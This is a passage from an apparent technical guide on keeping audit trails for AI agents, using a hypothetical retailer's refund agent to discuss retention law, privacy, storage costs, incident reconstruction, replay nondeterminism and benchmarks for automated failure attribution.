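A seeded test event is an artificial event that should produce known records. Every hour, the retailer could run a test conversation about a cracked kettle, using a simulated payment service, and check that all 13 model and tool calls appear in the store. The records need a label so that nobody counts them as real refunds. If a fault randomly dropped 1 percent of records, a single test would have about a 12 percent chance of detecting it, but a day's 24 tests would have about a 96 percent chance.

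The tests must cover rare events as well as refunds. The payment cap may change only twice a year, but the retailer would badly need the record if someone changed it improperly. Staff can make a harmless change to a test account every day and check that the trail records both the change and who made it. A similar test of access keys at OpenAI could plausibly have revealed the missing events within a day.

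Reconciliation counts cover real traffic. Every night, the retailer should compare several pairs of records:

- payments listed by the payment service and outcome records in the audit trail
- intent records and outcome records
- model calls in the harness's records and calls in the provider's usage report
- refunds above $100 and approvals from the refunds desk

Small differences are normal around midnight, when the harness may authorize a refund just before the day ends and the payment goes through just after. The retailer can match those refunds the next morning and investigate any differences that remain. For model calls, it may have to compare totals if the provider's report doesn't list individual calls.

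Alerts on falling volume help where no second record exists. After losing its audit events, OpenAI added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. Watching only the total would not be enough. If all of the refunds desk's roughly 150 daily approval records disappeared, the retailer's daily total of 130,000 would fall by only about 0.1 percent. OpenAI also began recording in its main database which person or program made each change, so that it could recover this information from a second source.

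When a test finds a gap, the retailer should add a record of it, with the period, the types of event affected and the cause, if known. Sharif requires something similar after a crash. An auditor who reviews that afternoon's records months later can then see that they are incomplete and won't take a missing approval as proof that nobody approved the refund.

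## How long to keep the record: law, privacy and cost

If the retailer deletes its audit trail after 60 days, it can't answer the auditor who asks in December about a September refund, however well built the trail was.

Record-keeping laws can require a system to log certain events, require a company to keep its records for a set time, or both. People often confuse these two duties. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before anyone was deploying AI agents.

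### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts the two duties in separate articles. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's copy, covers design and requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks or substantial changes to the system, and help its maker and user monitor it. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification.

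The EU AI Act requires both providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 19 covers providers, and Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, though other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override this. A marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that this year's amendments kept the six-month minimum.

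Some investigations need records more than six months old. In October 2026, OpenAI was checking agent runs from as far back as November 2025. Under Article 18, providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator may be able to learn how it was designed long after the logs of its actions are gone.

None of these duties applies yet. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

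- *December 2, 2027* for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring
- *August 2, 2028* for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices

The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also exempts most high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A company could put a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and stay outside the logging rules until it significantly changes the agent's design. The exemption doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change, which matters for agents because teams replace models often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

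The amended Act adds no logging rule for agents. It mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that determines which assessment bodies may examine which systems. Article 12 leaves open whether a retrieved document or the result of a tool call is an event that the system must be able to record. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding practical guide to record-keeping, but common European standards are still pending.

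The phrase "under their control" is also hard to apply when a model runs on another company's servers. A hiring firm can keep what its harness sends and receives, but not the reasoning text that the model's developer withholds. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement is the obvious place to settle who keeps which logs.

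The six-month rule covers only logs that the system generates automatically. It doesn't cover a manager's emailed approval of a release, so a deployer could comply fully and still lose the governance records in its audit trail.

### Broker-dealer records in the United States

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is much older and stricter about keeping records. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires them to keep some core records for six years and business communications for three, with each record easily accessible for its first two years. If a regulator asks for an electronic record, the firm must produce it immediately.

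Under the SEC's amended rule, a firm can keep electronic records in write-once storage, which used to be the only choice, or in a system with a "complete time-stamped audit trail". The audit trail in this rule is the history of a stored record. It must include every modification and deletion, the time of each, the individual responsible where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original. A broker could meet this standard for every message its AI assistant sends without knowing which documents were in the model's input.

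The rule covers communications relating to the firm's "business as such". A message to a customer about a trade clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the rule covers the text that a harness assembles for a model, or messages between the firm's AI agents. The rule includes inter-office memoranda, so a regulator could argue that agent messages are the modern equivalent.

The SEC may soon change this wording. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had two record-keeping proposals on its October agenda, one to clarify or remove the "business as such" criterion. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, had asked for narrower coverage and a uniform three-year retention period. Investment advisers must currently keep records for five years. A narrower rule could exclude prompts from the records firms must keep.

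FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, seems to want firms to keep more records of AI use. Its monitoring recommendations for generative AI include logging prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version a firm used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). These recommendations don't settle what Rule 17a-4 requires. A broker-dealer that deploys an agent today would be prudent to keep the prompts for at least three years, because it can delete them later if the rule turns out not to cover them.

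Two older provisions of Rule 17a-4 would also suit agents. The first requires a firm to be able to produce its reports on unusual account activity for 18 months. If a change to its computer system means it can no longer reproduce a report in the original format, it must supply a record explaining each change that affected the report. The second requires a firm to keep its procedures manuals until three years after it stops using them, so the period can't end while employees are still following them.

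### Medicines, health care and hiring

Three other American rules often come up in discussions of AI logging.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must log or keep | How long | Unclear for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies that keep electronic records required by the Food and Drug Administration, such as drug manufacturers | A time-stamped trail of operators' entries and of changes to records | As long as the underlying record | Whether an agent is an "operator", and whether its input belongs in the trail |
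| HIPAA Security Rule | Health insurers, most health care providers and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient information | No explicit period for activity logs | How much detail about an agent's access is enough |
| California's employment rules on automated decisions | Employers with five or more employees | Data that an automated system used or produced in employment decisions | Four years | Whether intermediate outputs and reasoning text count as data the system produced |

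The FDA rule has the same limitation as Rule 17a-4. If an agent enters a wrong temperature in a drug's manufacturing record, the audit trail shows the entry, the account and the time, but the rule doesn't explicitly require keeping the text that led the model to generate the entry. The FDA has also said since 2003 that it will not fully enforce some of Part 11's audit-trail provisions, although other FDA rules may still require the records.

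HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires activity logs but sets no retention period for them. Its six-year retention rule applies to policies and other required documentation. Some compliance staff keep activity logs for six years too, in case a regulator treats them as documentation.

California's rule, in force since October 2025, is the most demanding. It covers the data that an automated system used, which could reasonably include the full input to the model, so an employer whose agent ranks job applicants should plan to keep prompts for four years. The four years run from the date the employer makes the record or the employment decision, whichever is later.

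The refund agent probably falls outside all five regimes. Refunding a customer for a cracked kettle is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the retailer is neither a broker nor a hospital. That could change if the retailer let the agent decide which customers may pay in installments, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose like this also takes on the provider's duties.

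Even when no AI law requires it, the retailer has reasons to keep records. Tax and accounting rules typically require it to keep payment records for years, and customers can dispute card charges for months. The tribunal ruled on Jake Moffatt's case about 15 months after his chat with Air Canada's chatbot, and he had a screenshot of the chat. If the airline had deleted its copy after six months, it would have had nothing to compare with his screenshot.

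### Personal data in the prompts

The refund agent's full input for each conversation contains a name, an order history and often an address. Customers also volunteer details that nobody asked for, and if one mentions that the broken kettle scalded her, the record contains health information.

If some customers live in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the record. Two of its principles favor deletion. *Data minimization* limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and *storage limitation* stops it from keeping identifiable data longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but it may refuse where EU or national law requires it to keep the data or where it needs the data for a legal claim.

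"We might need it someday" is a weak purpose for keeping a record. Investigating wrong payments is a better one, but it justifies keeping a refund conversation for months more easily than for a decade, and it doesn't justify letting every engineer search the text.

Erasure also conflicts with protection against tampering. Write-once storage blocks deletion of a customer's message until the date the retailer set, and removing a record from a hash chain leaves a visible break. The retailer can avoid both problems by storing personal text outside the chained records and keeping only its hash in them. The chain still verifies after the retailer deletes the text.

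Even the hash can reveal personal data. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash every one and find the one that matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to each text before hashing it, store that number with the text and delete the two together.

### Four ways to limit the exposure

*Redaction before writing* removes names, addresses and similar details before the harness saves anything. It gives the strongest protection for the details it catches, because the retailer never stores them, but detection software misses some. If it catches 98 percent of them and a conversation contains five, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. For the refund agent, that is about 960 conversations a day. The software also removes text it should keep, such as order number 70412, which looks exactly like a US ZIP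 code.

An investigator can't recover redacted text. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong customer because the harness mixed up two orders. After redaction, the message and the order both contain "[NAME]", so the investigator can't see that the names didn't match.

*Tokenization* replaces each detail with a consistent substitute and keeps the real value in a separate table. (It is unrelated to the word fragments that models process.) In the mixed-up case, the investigator would see "PERSON-8841" in the message and "PERSON-2203" on the order, and could spot the mismatch without learning either name. But tokenization relies on the same imperfect detection software, and the GDPR still treats the result as personal data because someone with the table can reverse it. The model also received the original values, not the substitutes, so an investigator has to restore them before rerunning the call.

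A separate encrypted store holds the full text, while the audit trail holds a reference and a hash, similar to the arrangement OpenTelemetry recommends. Investigators can still read the full text, but it takes longer because they need permission and a key. If the content store has a 30-day limit and the audit trail has a one-year limit, most of the references will point to deleted text.

*Deleting keys* erases conversations if the software encrypts each one with its own key. This works even for copies in backups and write-once storage, where nobody can delete the encrypted text. Six months of conversations need about 1.8 million keys, which at 32 bytes each take up less than 60 megabytes. However, the key database needs backups too, and a deleted key survives in them until they expire. If the retailer keeps those backups for a year, an erasure takes a year to become final.

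| Method | What an investigator can still see | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The structure of the conversation and any details the software missed | The removed details, permanently |
| Tokenization | Whether two records concern the same person | Exact wording, unless someone grants access to the table |
| Encrypted store | Everything, after approval | Time |
| Key deletion | Everything until deletion, then only the unencrypted records | The whole conversation once the key is gone |

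The retailer's best choice is probably to encrypt each conversation with its own key, but only the parts that concern the customer. The system prompt, the tool definitions and version 9 of the returns page contain no personal data, and an investigator may need them long after the customer has asked for erasure. If the kettle customer has her conversation erased in November, what she wrote about the crack is gone, but in December the auditor can still see that the item had arrived six days before the refund, which policy text the model received, and that Brandt had authorized refunds of this size.

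### When a court forbids deletion

A court can override a company's deletion policy during a lawsuit, as happened in OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had used its articles without permission. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered the company to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete, including at a user's request or to comply with privacy law.

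The newspaper and other plaintiffs argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats afterward. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to a huge number of people with no connection to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still had to keep most of what it had already saved.

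Both sides had a point. Evidence that a company deletes during a lawsuit usually can't be recovered, while preserved data can be deleted later. But a user who had deleted a conversation about an illness had no say in whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI also faced further demands for the records. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

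The legal position was especially difficult for European users' data. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse to erase data because of a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims may have covered OpenAI, but a company in this position has to justify using it to a European regulator while complying with the American order.

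The retailer will face the same problem on a smaller scale. American law generally requires it to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so its deletion software needs a legal hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting particular records. The hold should cover one customer, one release or one period. If the only option is to stop all deletion, a dispute over one kettle would suspend the retailer's privacy policy for everyone. The software must also check for holds before it destroys a key, because destroying a key can't be undone.

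### What the model provider keeps

The 2025 preservation order covered OpenAI's ordinary API customers as well as people using ChatGPT. If a retailer on default terms had told its customers that OpenAI would delete their conversations within 30 days, the order would have made that untrue. The order did not cover API customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store inputs and outputs after processing them.

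OpenAI's standard API terms in 2025 let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and some features stored data separately. Zero retention required the company's approval. Anthropic offered a similar arrangement but could keep material longer if its software flagged a breach of the usage rules. Such terms differ by product and change often, so the retailer should check the contract for each feature it uses and ask what happens to flagged content.

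Neither default retention nor zero retention gives the retailer an audit trail. Under a 30-day limit, the provider's copy of a September conversation is deleted before the auditor asks for it in December. With zero retention, the provider keeps no copy, and the response identifier saved by the harness is much less useful because the provider's staff can't use it to find the text of the call. A retailer that chooses zero retention for its customers' sake must keep a complete record itself.

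### What storage costs

Companies in the Dynatrace survey discarded logs partly to save money. For the refund agent, that would make little sense. At 20 kilobytes per model call and 2 kilobytes per tool call, it writes:

80,000 × 20 KB + 50,000 × 2 KB = 1.7 GB a day

Six months of records come to about 311 GB, less than many laptops can hold.

The price depends on where the retailer stores the records. Object storage keeps files cheaply but doesn't index their contents. Amazon's US list price in 2025 was $0.023 per gigabyte per month, plus $0.005 per thousand files written. An indexed monitoring service lets engineers search every record within seconds. Datadog's list price was $0.10 per gigabyte received, plus $1.70 per million records kept searchable for 15 days.

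| Storage | Records kept for | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | 6 months | $9 |
| Object storage | 7 years | $101 |
| Indexed service | 15 days | $12 |
| Indexed service | 6 months | About $86, if the price per record rises in proportion to time |

These costs are for a full store and exclude discounts, taxes and search fees. Small choices about how records are written can matter as much as the retention period. The table assumes one file per conversation in object storage. If the harness wrote a separate file for each call, the writing fees would rise from $1.50 to $19.50 a month, well above the $7 for six months of storage. In the indexed service, writing ten short log lines per call instead of one record would raise the 15-day bill from $12 to about $71.

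The retailer could also save space by storing repeated text once. If the system prompt, tool definitions and policy pages make up 15 of the 20 kilobytes in a typical model call, the harness can save each version once and refer to it afterward, which cuts daily volume to about 0.5 GB. The harness should still hash the complete input so that an investigator who reassembles it can confirm that nothing is missing or out of order.

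Cost is a stronger reason to limit retention for a company a thousand times larger, which would pay about $9,000 a month to keep six months of records in object storage and perhaps $86,000 to keep them indexed. For a retailer of this size, the main drawback of long retention is the harm if someone steals the data. A thief could take more than 25 million conversations from seven years of records, compared with 1.8 million from six months.

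### Why sampling fails an audit

Engineers often cut costs by keeping only a sample of their traces. This works well for measuring performance. If the retailer keeps one conversation in ten, it still has 1,000 a day for estimating how long customers wait for a reply, and the other 9,000 would barely change the estimate.

Even a large sample of conversations hardly helps an auditor who asks about particular refunds. If the harness keeps one conversation in ten, an auditor who picks five refunds has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding records of all five and a 59 percent chance of finding none. Sampling individual calls would be worse, because a conversation with 13 calls would almost never be kept in full.

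The sample can also miss small incidents entirely. If a faulty release affects 20 conversations before someone withdraws it, the sample would contain two of them on average and would have a 12 percent chance of containing none.

Some tools wait until a run has finished and keep its record only if it was slow or produced an error. This improves debugging, but it would discard the records of most wrong refunds, because those runs finish at normal speed without an error. Keeping every run that ends in a payment would save those records, but it would still miss the runs in which the agent wrongly refused a customer.

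Sampling also makes missing records harder to detect. If the harness discards 90 percent of conversations on purpose, nobody can tell whether a gap in the sequence numbers is intended or a fault unless the harness also records which conversations it discarded.

The retailer can safely keep only a sample of the data that no outsider will ask about, such as processor load or how long each search took. It should keep the records of every model call, tool call, check and approval.

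### A retention schedule

A team that keeps every record can still keep some longer than others. A tiered schedule sets how long to keep each record based on how long someone might need it and how much personal data it contains.

| Records | Where | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Performance data, sampled | Indexed service | 15 days |
| Calls, without customers' text | Indexed service | 30 days, with a copy in object storage for 1 year |
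| Full text of conversations without a refund | Encrypted object storage | 6 months |
| Full text of conversations with a refund | Encrypted object storage | 1 year |
| Checks, approvals, payment keys and results | Write-once storage | 7 years, with the accounts |
| Releases, prompts, policy pages, evaluations and waivers | Write-once storage | 7 years after last use |
| Anything under a legal hold or part of an incident | Where it already is | Until a named person releases it |

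The six-month and one-year periods are judgments. The retailer could afford to keep every conversation for seven years, but it would struggle to justify that to a customer. It keeps conversations with a refund for one year to cover an annual audit. Conversations without a refund are kept for only six months because no money moved, although some contain a wrong refusal or a bad promise. Six months should be enough for most of those customers to complain, and a complaint should automatically place a hold on the conversation. Air Canada was already corresponding with Moffatt about its chatbot in February 2023, about three months after the chat, so a rule like this would have saved the record.

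The seven years for a release record start when the retailer last uses the release, as with a broker's procedures manual. The refund agent's September 1 release might stay in service for two years. If the retailer deleted the record six months after creating it, every later conversation would link to a release that nobody could look up.

The deletion software should log what it deletes, including the period, the type of record, the rule it applied and the number of conversations removed. Without this log, an auditor who finds no text for a refund from two years ago can't tell whether the text was deleted on schedule or to hide something.

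Conversations also end up in places the schedule doesn't cover. An engineer copies 500 of them into a test set, a reviewer pastes one into a chat message, and finance exports a month of them to a spreadsheet. The retailer can check for such copies by creating a fictitious customer with an unusual name, running a few conversations in that name, and including them in its ordinary tests and exports. An employee then requests erasure of the customer's data and searches for the name in every system that might hold a copy.

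## Reconstructing an incident from the record

On the morning of October 16, the retailer's finance department reports that refunds on clearance goods have jumped. The current returns page, version 9, lets customers return clearance goods only if the goods are faulty. Version 8, which expired on August 31, also let customers return them after a change of mind. On October 5, a scheduled job rebuilt the index that the refund agent searches and added version 8 from an archive folder. Since then, the agent has cited the expired page to customers and paid refunds under it. An automatic check for the current returns page passed because the index contained both versions. The payment service approved the refunds because its rules cover the delivery date, the amount and the $100 limit, but not whether the goods were on clearance.

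The investigators know only what finance has told them. They can work out the rest from the records, provided they don't destroy evidence or settle on a cause too early.

### The order of work

| Step | On the refund agent | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence that will soon disappear | Copy the search index and put a hold on October's conversations | The copy, its hash and the time of the hold |
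| 2. Stop or restrict the system | Send every clearance refund to the refunds desk | The payment service's last automatic clearance refund |
| 3. Find the first bad case | Search past refunds for clearance goods with the reason "changed mind" | Order records and the arguments of each payment request |
| 4. List everyone affected | Find every conversation in which the model's input contained version 8 | Stored search results and model inputs |
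| 5. Build the timeline | Set releases, rebuilds and page edits beside the daily count of wrong refunds | Lifecycle events |
| 6. Form rival explanations | Write down what each one predicts | Prompt version, model name, document versions |
| 7. Test them by replay | Rerun the deciding model call with one thing changed | Full model input, settings and model snapshot |
| 8. Fix the cause and add the case to the tests | Correct the index and the refund rules | Release record and evaluation results |

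If an engineer suspects the index, rebuilding it immediately would stop the wrong refunds but destroy the best evidence of what caused them. The retailer should send the model provider the response identifiers of some affected calls and ask it to keep its logs of those calls.

The team should preserve evidence before stopping payments here because the losses are slow. The agent is paying about 120 wrong refunds a day, or $200 an hour, so taking ten minutes to copy the index costs about $33. If a runaway loop were paying refunds up to the hourly cap, the team should stop payments first. In either case, it should stop them by switching off the payment tool and leave the servers running, because a restart erases anything held only in memory.

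In step 3, the team searches past records for refunds that meet its failure criterion. It finds at most two a day through October 4 and about 120 a day from October 5, totaling 1,320 refunds and $52,800. The earliest match is from September 22, but an employee had approved that refund as a goodwill gesture. The first bad case of this incident is a refund at 8:14 a.m. on October 5, the day the count jumps.

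A list of wrong refunds leaves out some of the customers affected. Suppose version 8 was in the model's input in 4,100 conversations. In most of those without a wrong refund, the customer was asking about something else, such as a cracked kettle. But the agent told 240 customers they could return clearance goods that they haven't yet sent back. A search of payments would miss these customers because no money has moved. After *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the retailer would be wise to honor those promises.

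The timeline combines records from systems with different clocks. If the index server logs in UTC and the harness logs in local time, a rebuild can appear hours before or after it happened. Within a conversation, the links between records show the order of events more reliably than the timestamps do.

### Rival explanations

The timeline shows three possible causes. The retailer held a clearance sale in the last week of September. On the evening of October 4, a new system prompt, version 18, went out to half of all conversations. The index rebuild followed at 2:10 the next morning. An investigator who looked only at what changed just before the incident could blame any of the three, so the team should write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the records.

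| Explanation | Prediction | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| The sale brought more returns | More requests, but the agent pays the same share of them | The share paid rises from 2 to 94 percent |
| Prompt 18 made the agent more lenient | Most wrong refunds come from conversations with prompt 18 | Half come from conversations with prompt 17 |
| The provider changed the model | A new model name, or a shift in the daily test conversations | Neither |
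| The index supplied an expired page | Version 8 is in the input for the wrong refunds | It is in the input for 1,309 of the 1,320 |

The sale and the prompt are now unlikely causes. A change at the provider is harder to rule out, because some changes would not show up in the model name or the daily tests.

The last row doesn't prove that version 8 of the page affected the refunds. That version has a paragraph about returning clearance goods, so the search would tend to retrieve it whenever a customer asked about them. It would be in the input for most clearance refunds even if it had no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the page made a difference, the team has to change it and run the model again.

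### Testing an explanation by replay

The team picks 20 of the wrong refunds. For each one, it reruns the model call that requested the payment ten times with the stored input and ten times with the paragraph on clearance goods replaced by the one from version 9. Suppose the model requests a refund in 188 of the 200 unchanged reruns and 3 of the 200 changed ones. Any edit to the input can affect a model's output, so the team also needs a control in which it rewords an unrelated paragraph. If the model still requests a refund in about 188 of 200 control reruns, the drop to 3 came from changing the clearance paragraph specifically.

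Three kinds of rerun answer different questions.

| Kind of rerun | What it tests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with recorded tool results | How the model responds to the information it had at the time | The model requests something the record doesn't contain |
| Search on the saved copy of the old index | Why the search returned version 8 | The search software has changed since then |
| Live rerun | How the whole system behaves today | The tools have changed, or the agent pays real money |

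In a replay with recorded results, the harness returns the stored result whenever the model makes a tool call. If the model tries to look up an order that wasn't looked up in the original conversation, there is no stored result. The team should end that replay and count it as a divergence rather than make up a result.

Rerunning the agent on live systems can hide the cause of an incident. Once engineers have corrected the index, the agent retrieves version 9 and refuses the refund, so someone may wrongly conclude that the index didn't cause the error. The order database will also show that the customer already has the money, which could change the model's answer for a different reason.

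### Why a replay is not a repetition

Even with identical input, a rerun may not reproduce the original output. One reason is that the serving software usually samples each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the output should be the same every time.

In practice, it often isn't, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. In a language model, a tiny difference like this can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that token.

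Other customers' requests can affect the order of addition. A provider's servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which changes with server load, affects how the software divides up the sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies this as the main reason that nearly all model services give varying output. The lab rejected the more common explanation that the variation comes from processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

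To demonstrate the effect, the lab sent an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When it replaced the routines involved with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's summary of the work, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 percent. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added batch-invariant modes. These help companies that run their own models, but a retailer that buys model calls from a provider usually can't choose how the provider does its arithmetic.

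Providers also retire models. If the provider has withdrawn the snapshot that served the October conversations, the team can run the stored inputs only on a successor. A successor's refusal to issue the refund doesn't show that the old model would have refused it too. The team should check the retirement date on the first day of an investigation and finish its replays before the model is retired. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version and runtime environment, on site if necessary.

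Because outputs vary, one clean rerun means very little. If a fault appears in 10 percent of reruns, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The team therefore needs 29 reruns. After only ten, it would still have a 35 percent chance of having seen nothing wrong.

| Share of reruns that show the fault | Reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once |
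|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.8 percent | 373 |

The same numbers apply to testing a fix. Twenty-nine clean reruns after a repair are good evidence that the fault now appears in less than 10 percent of runs, but not proof that it is gone. The formula also holds only if the reruns are independent. If the fault depends on the provider's load, 29 reruns on a quiet Sunday night may all miss it.

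### Can a model find the faulty step?

Reading all 1,320 conversations at five minutes each would take 110 hours, so a team may want to give the job to a language model. Researchers call this automated failure attribution and have tested it mostly on multi-agent systems.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known benchmark, which is built from failures of 127 multi-agent systems on general research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling 184 failures with the responsible agent and the decisive step. GPT-4o then read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The best average accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent, from reading everything at once, and 14.2 percent for the step, from reading one step at a time.

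TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, covers all the errors in a run, whereas Who&When covers only the decisive one (*DCFA*, 2026). TRAIL contains 148 annotated runs. When TRAIL was released, the best model scored 11 percent at finding errors and naming their type.

Newer models do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model turn the log into a graph of which steps passed information to which, then follow the links backward from the visible failure and check each one against the log. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When for judges that didn't have the correct answer to the original question.

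| Judge | Automatically generated systems, up to 10 steps | Hand-built system, up to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 percent | 4.2 percent |
| GPT-4o, best of three methods | 16.6 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 46.4 percent | 22.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 with the graph | 55.2 percent | 29.3 percent |

Most of the improvement over GPT-4o comes with the newer model, and the graph adds less. The 55.2 percent is a record by 3.6 points, but on 125 failures that is only four or five more correct answers, well within the range of chance. On the automatically generated systems, the graph method came within three steps of the right one 84 percent of the time, but three steps is a wide margin in runs of at most ten. On the hand-built system, the 29.3 percent is 17 of 58 failures.

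*CatchBench* (2026) reports similar results for the latest models under a simpler setup that cut each step to 1,500 characters. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 picked the decisive step in 45 to 50 percent of runs, depending on the repeat.

Larger benchmarks have problems too. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers made each one by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping it only if the run then failed. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but the method can also leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, reasoning text stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7 percent of the time. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on that part, then lost up to 99 points when the researchers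 added more reasoning text after the error. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore not enough reason for a company to buy an attribution tool.

The retailer could still use a model to suggest where to look first. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak judges correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures across a whole set of runs. If a judge identifies the policy search as the cause in most of the 1,320 conversations, that is a useful lead. But combining many answers removes only random errors. If the judge tends to pick whichever step comes last, the combined result will have the same bias.

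### What a fuller record adds

Two 2026 studies tested whether better records help find the cause of a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with the complete input to every step, then removed parts of the record and had GPT-4o look for the cause again.

| Record available to the judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66 percent | 30 percent |
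| Without the agents' configuration and the system's design | 57 percent | 23 percent |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56 percent | 19 percent |
| Outputs only | 54 percent | 17 percent |

The full record raised step accuracy by about three-quarters compared with outputs alone. Removing the inputs lowered it more than removing the configuration, which makes sense because a wrong output may be a reasonable response to a wrong input. The researchers judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When, which contains only outputs.

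The judge could then test up to three suspected steps by changing the input at each one and watching the next three steps. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. The result suggests that replay is better for checking a good hypothesis than for finding one, but it may also reflect GPT-4o's limits, since the same model proposed the steps to test.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, studied a fault much like the expired returns page. In their synthetic workflows, one component picks a reference that is valid but wrong for the task, such as an outdated version. A later component follows the reference correctly and updates the wrong record. The paper tested whether five recent models could determine if a run had failed and where the fault began.

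With the full record, all five models detected almost every failure, and their accuracy at finding the origin ranged from 34 percent for Qwen 3.7 Max to 97 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Zhu and Pu then cut the record to a conservative set of fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions can express. The models still detected nearly all the failures, but none found the origin more than 0.5 percent of the time. In 99 percent of cases, they picked the step where the damage became visible. A team that keeps only this kind of record would know that a refund was wrong but would probably investigate the payment instead of the step that caused the error.

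Removing only the content of each decision, such as which reference the component had picked, cut accuracy to zero for every model. The experiment partly guarantees a low score because it pairs runs that become identical without this content, so a judge that gives both runs the same answer can be right about at most one. Even so, the models could have scored up to 50 percent by guessing between the two possible origins, but they almost always chose a later step. On real failures from Chen and Wang's collection, the five models found the decisive step only 10 to 24 percent of the time with the full record, and none of the time without the content. The models therefore needed the content for real failures too, although their high scores on synthetic faults didn't carry over.

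Four of the five models did as well or better without the details of tool inputs and changes to records, perhaps because those details drew attention to later steps. This is a reason for an investigator to start from the decision and its sources, but it doesn't justify deleting any data.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models records that fitted two origins equally well, and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 88 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 13 percent. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rates for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to 39, 14 and 0 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer more often when the evidence was sufficient. Before relying on any judge, the retailer should test it on a few incidents with the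 decisive records removed.

### The first wrong step and the decisive step

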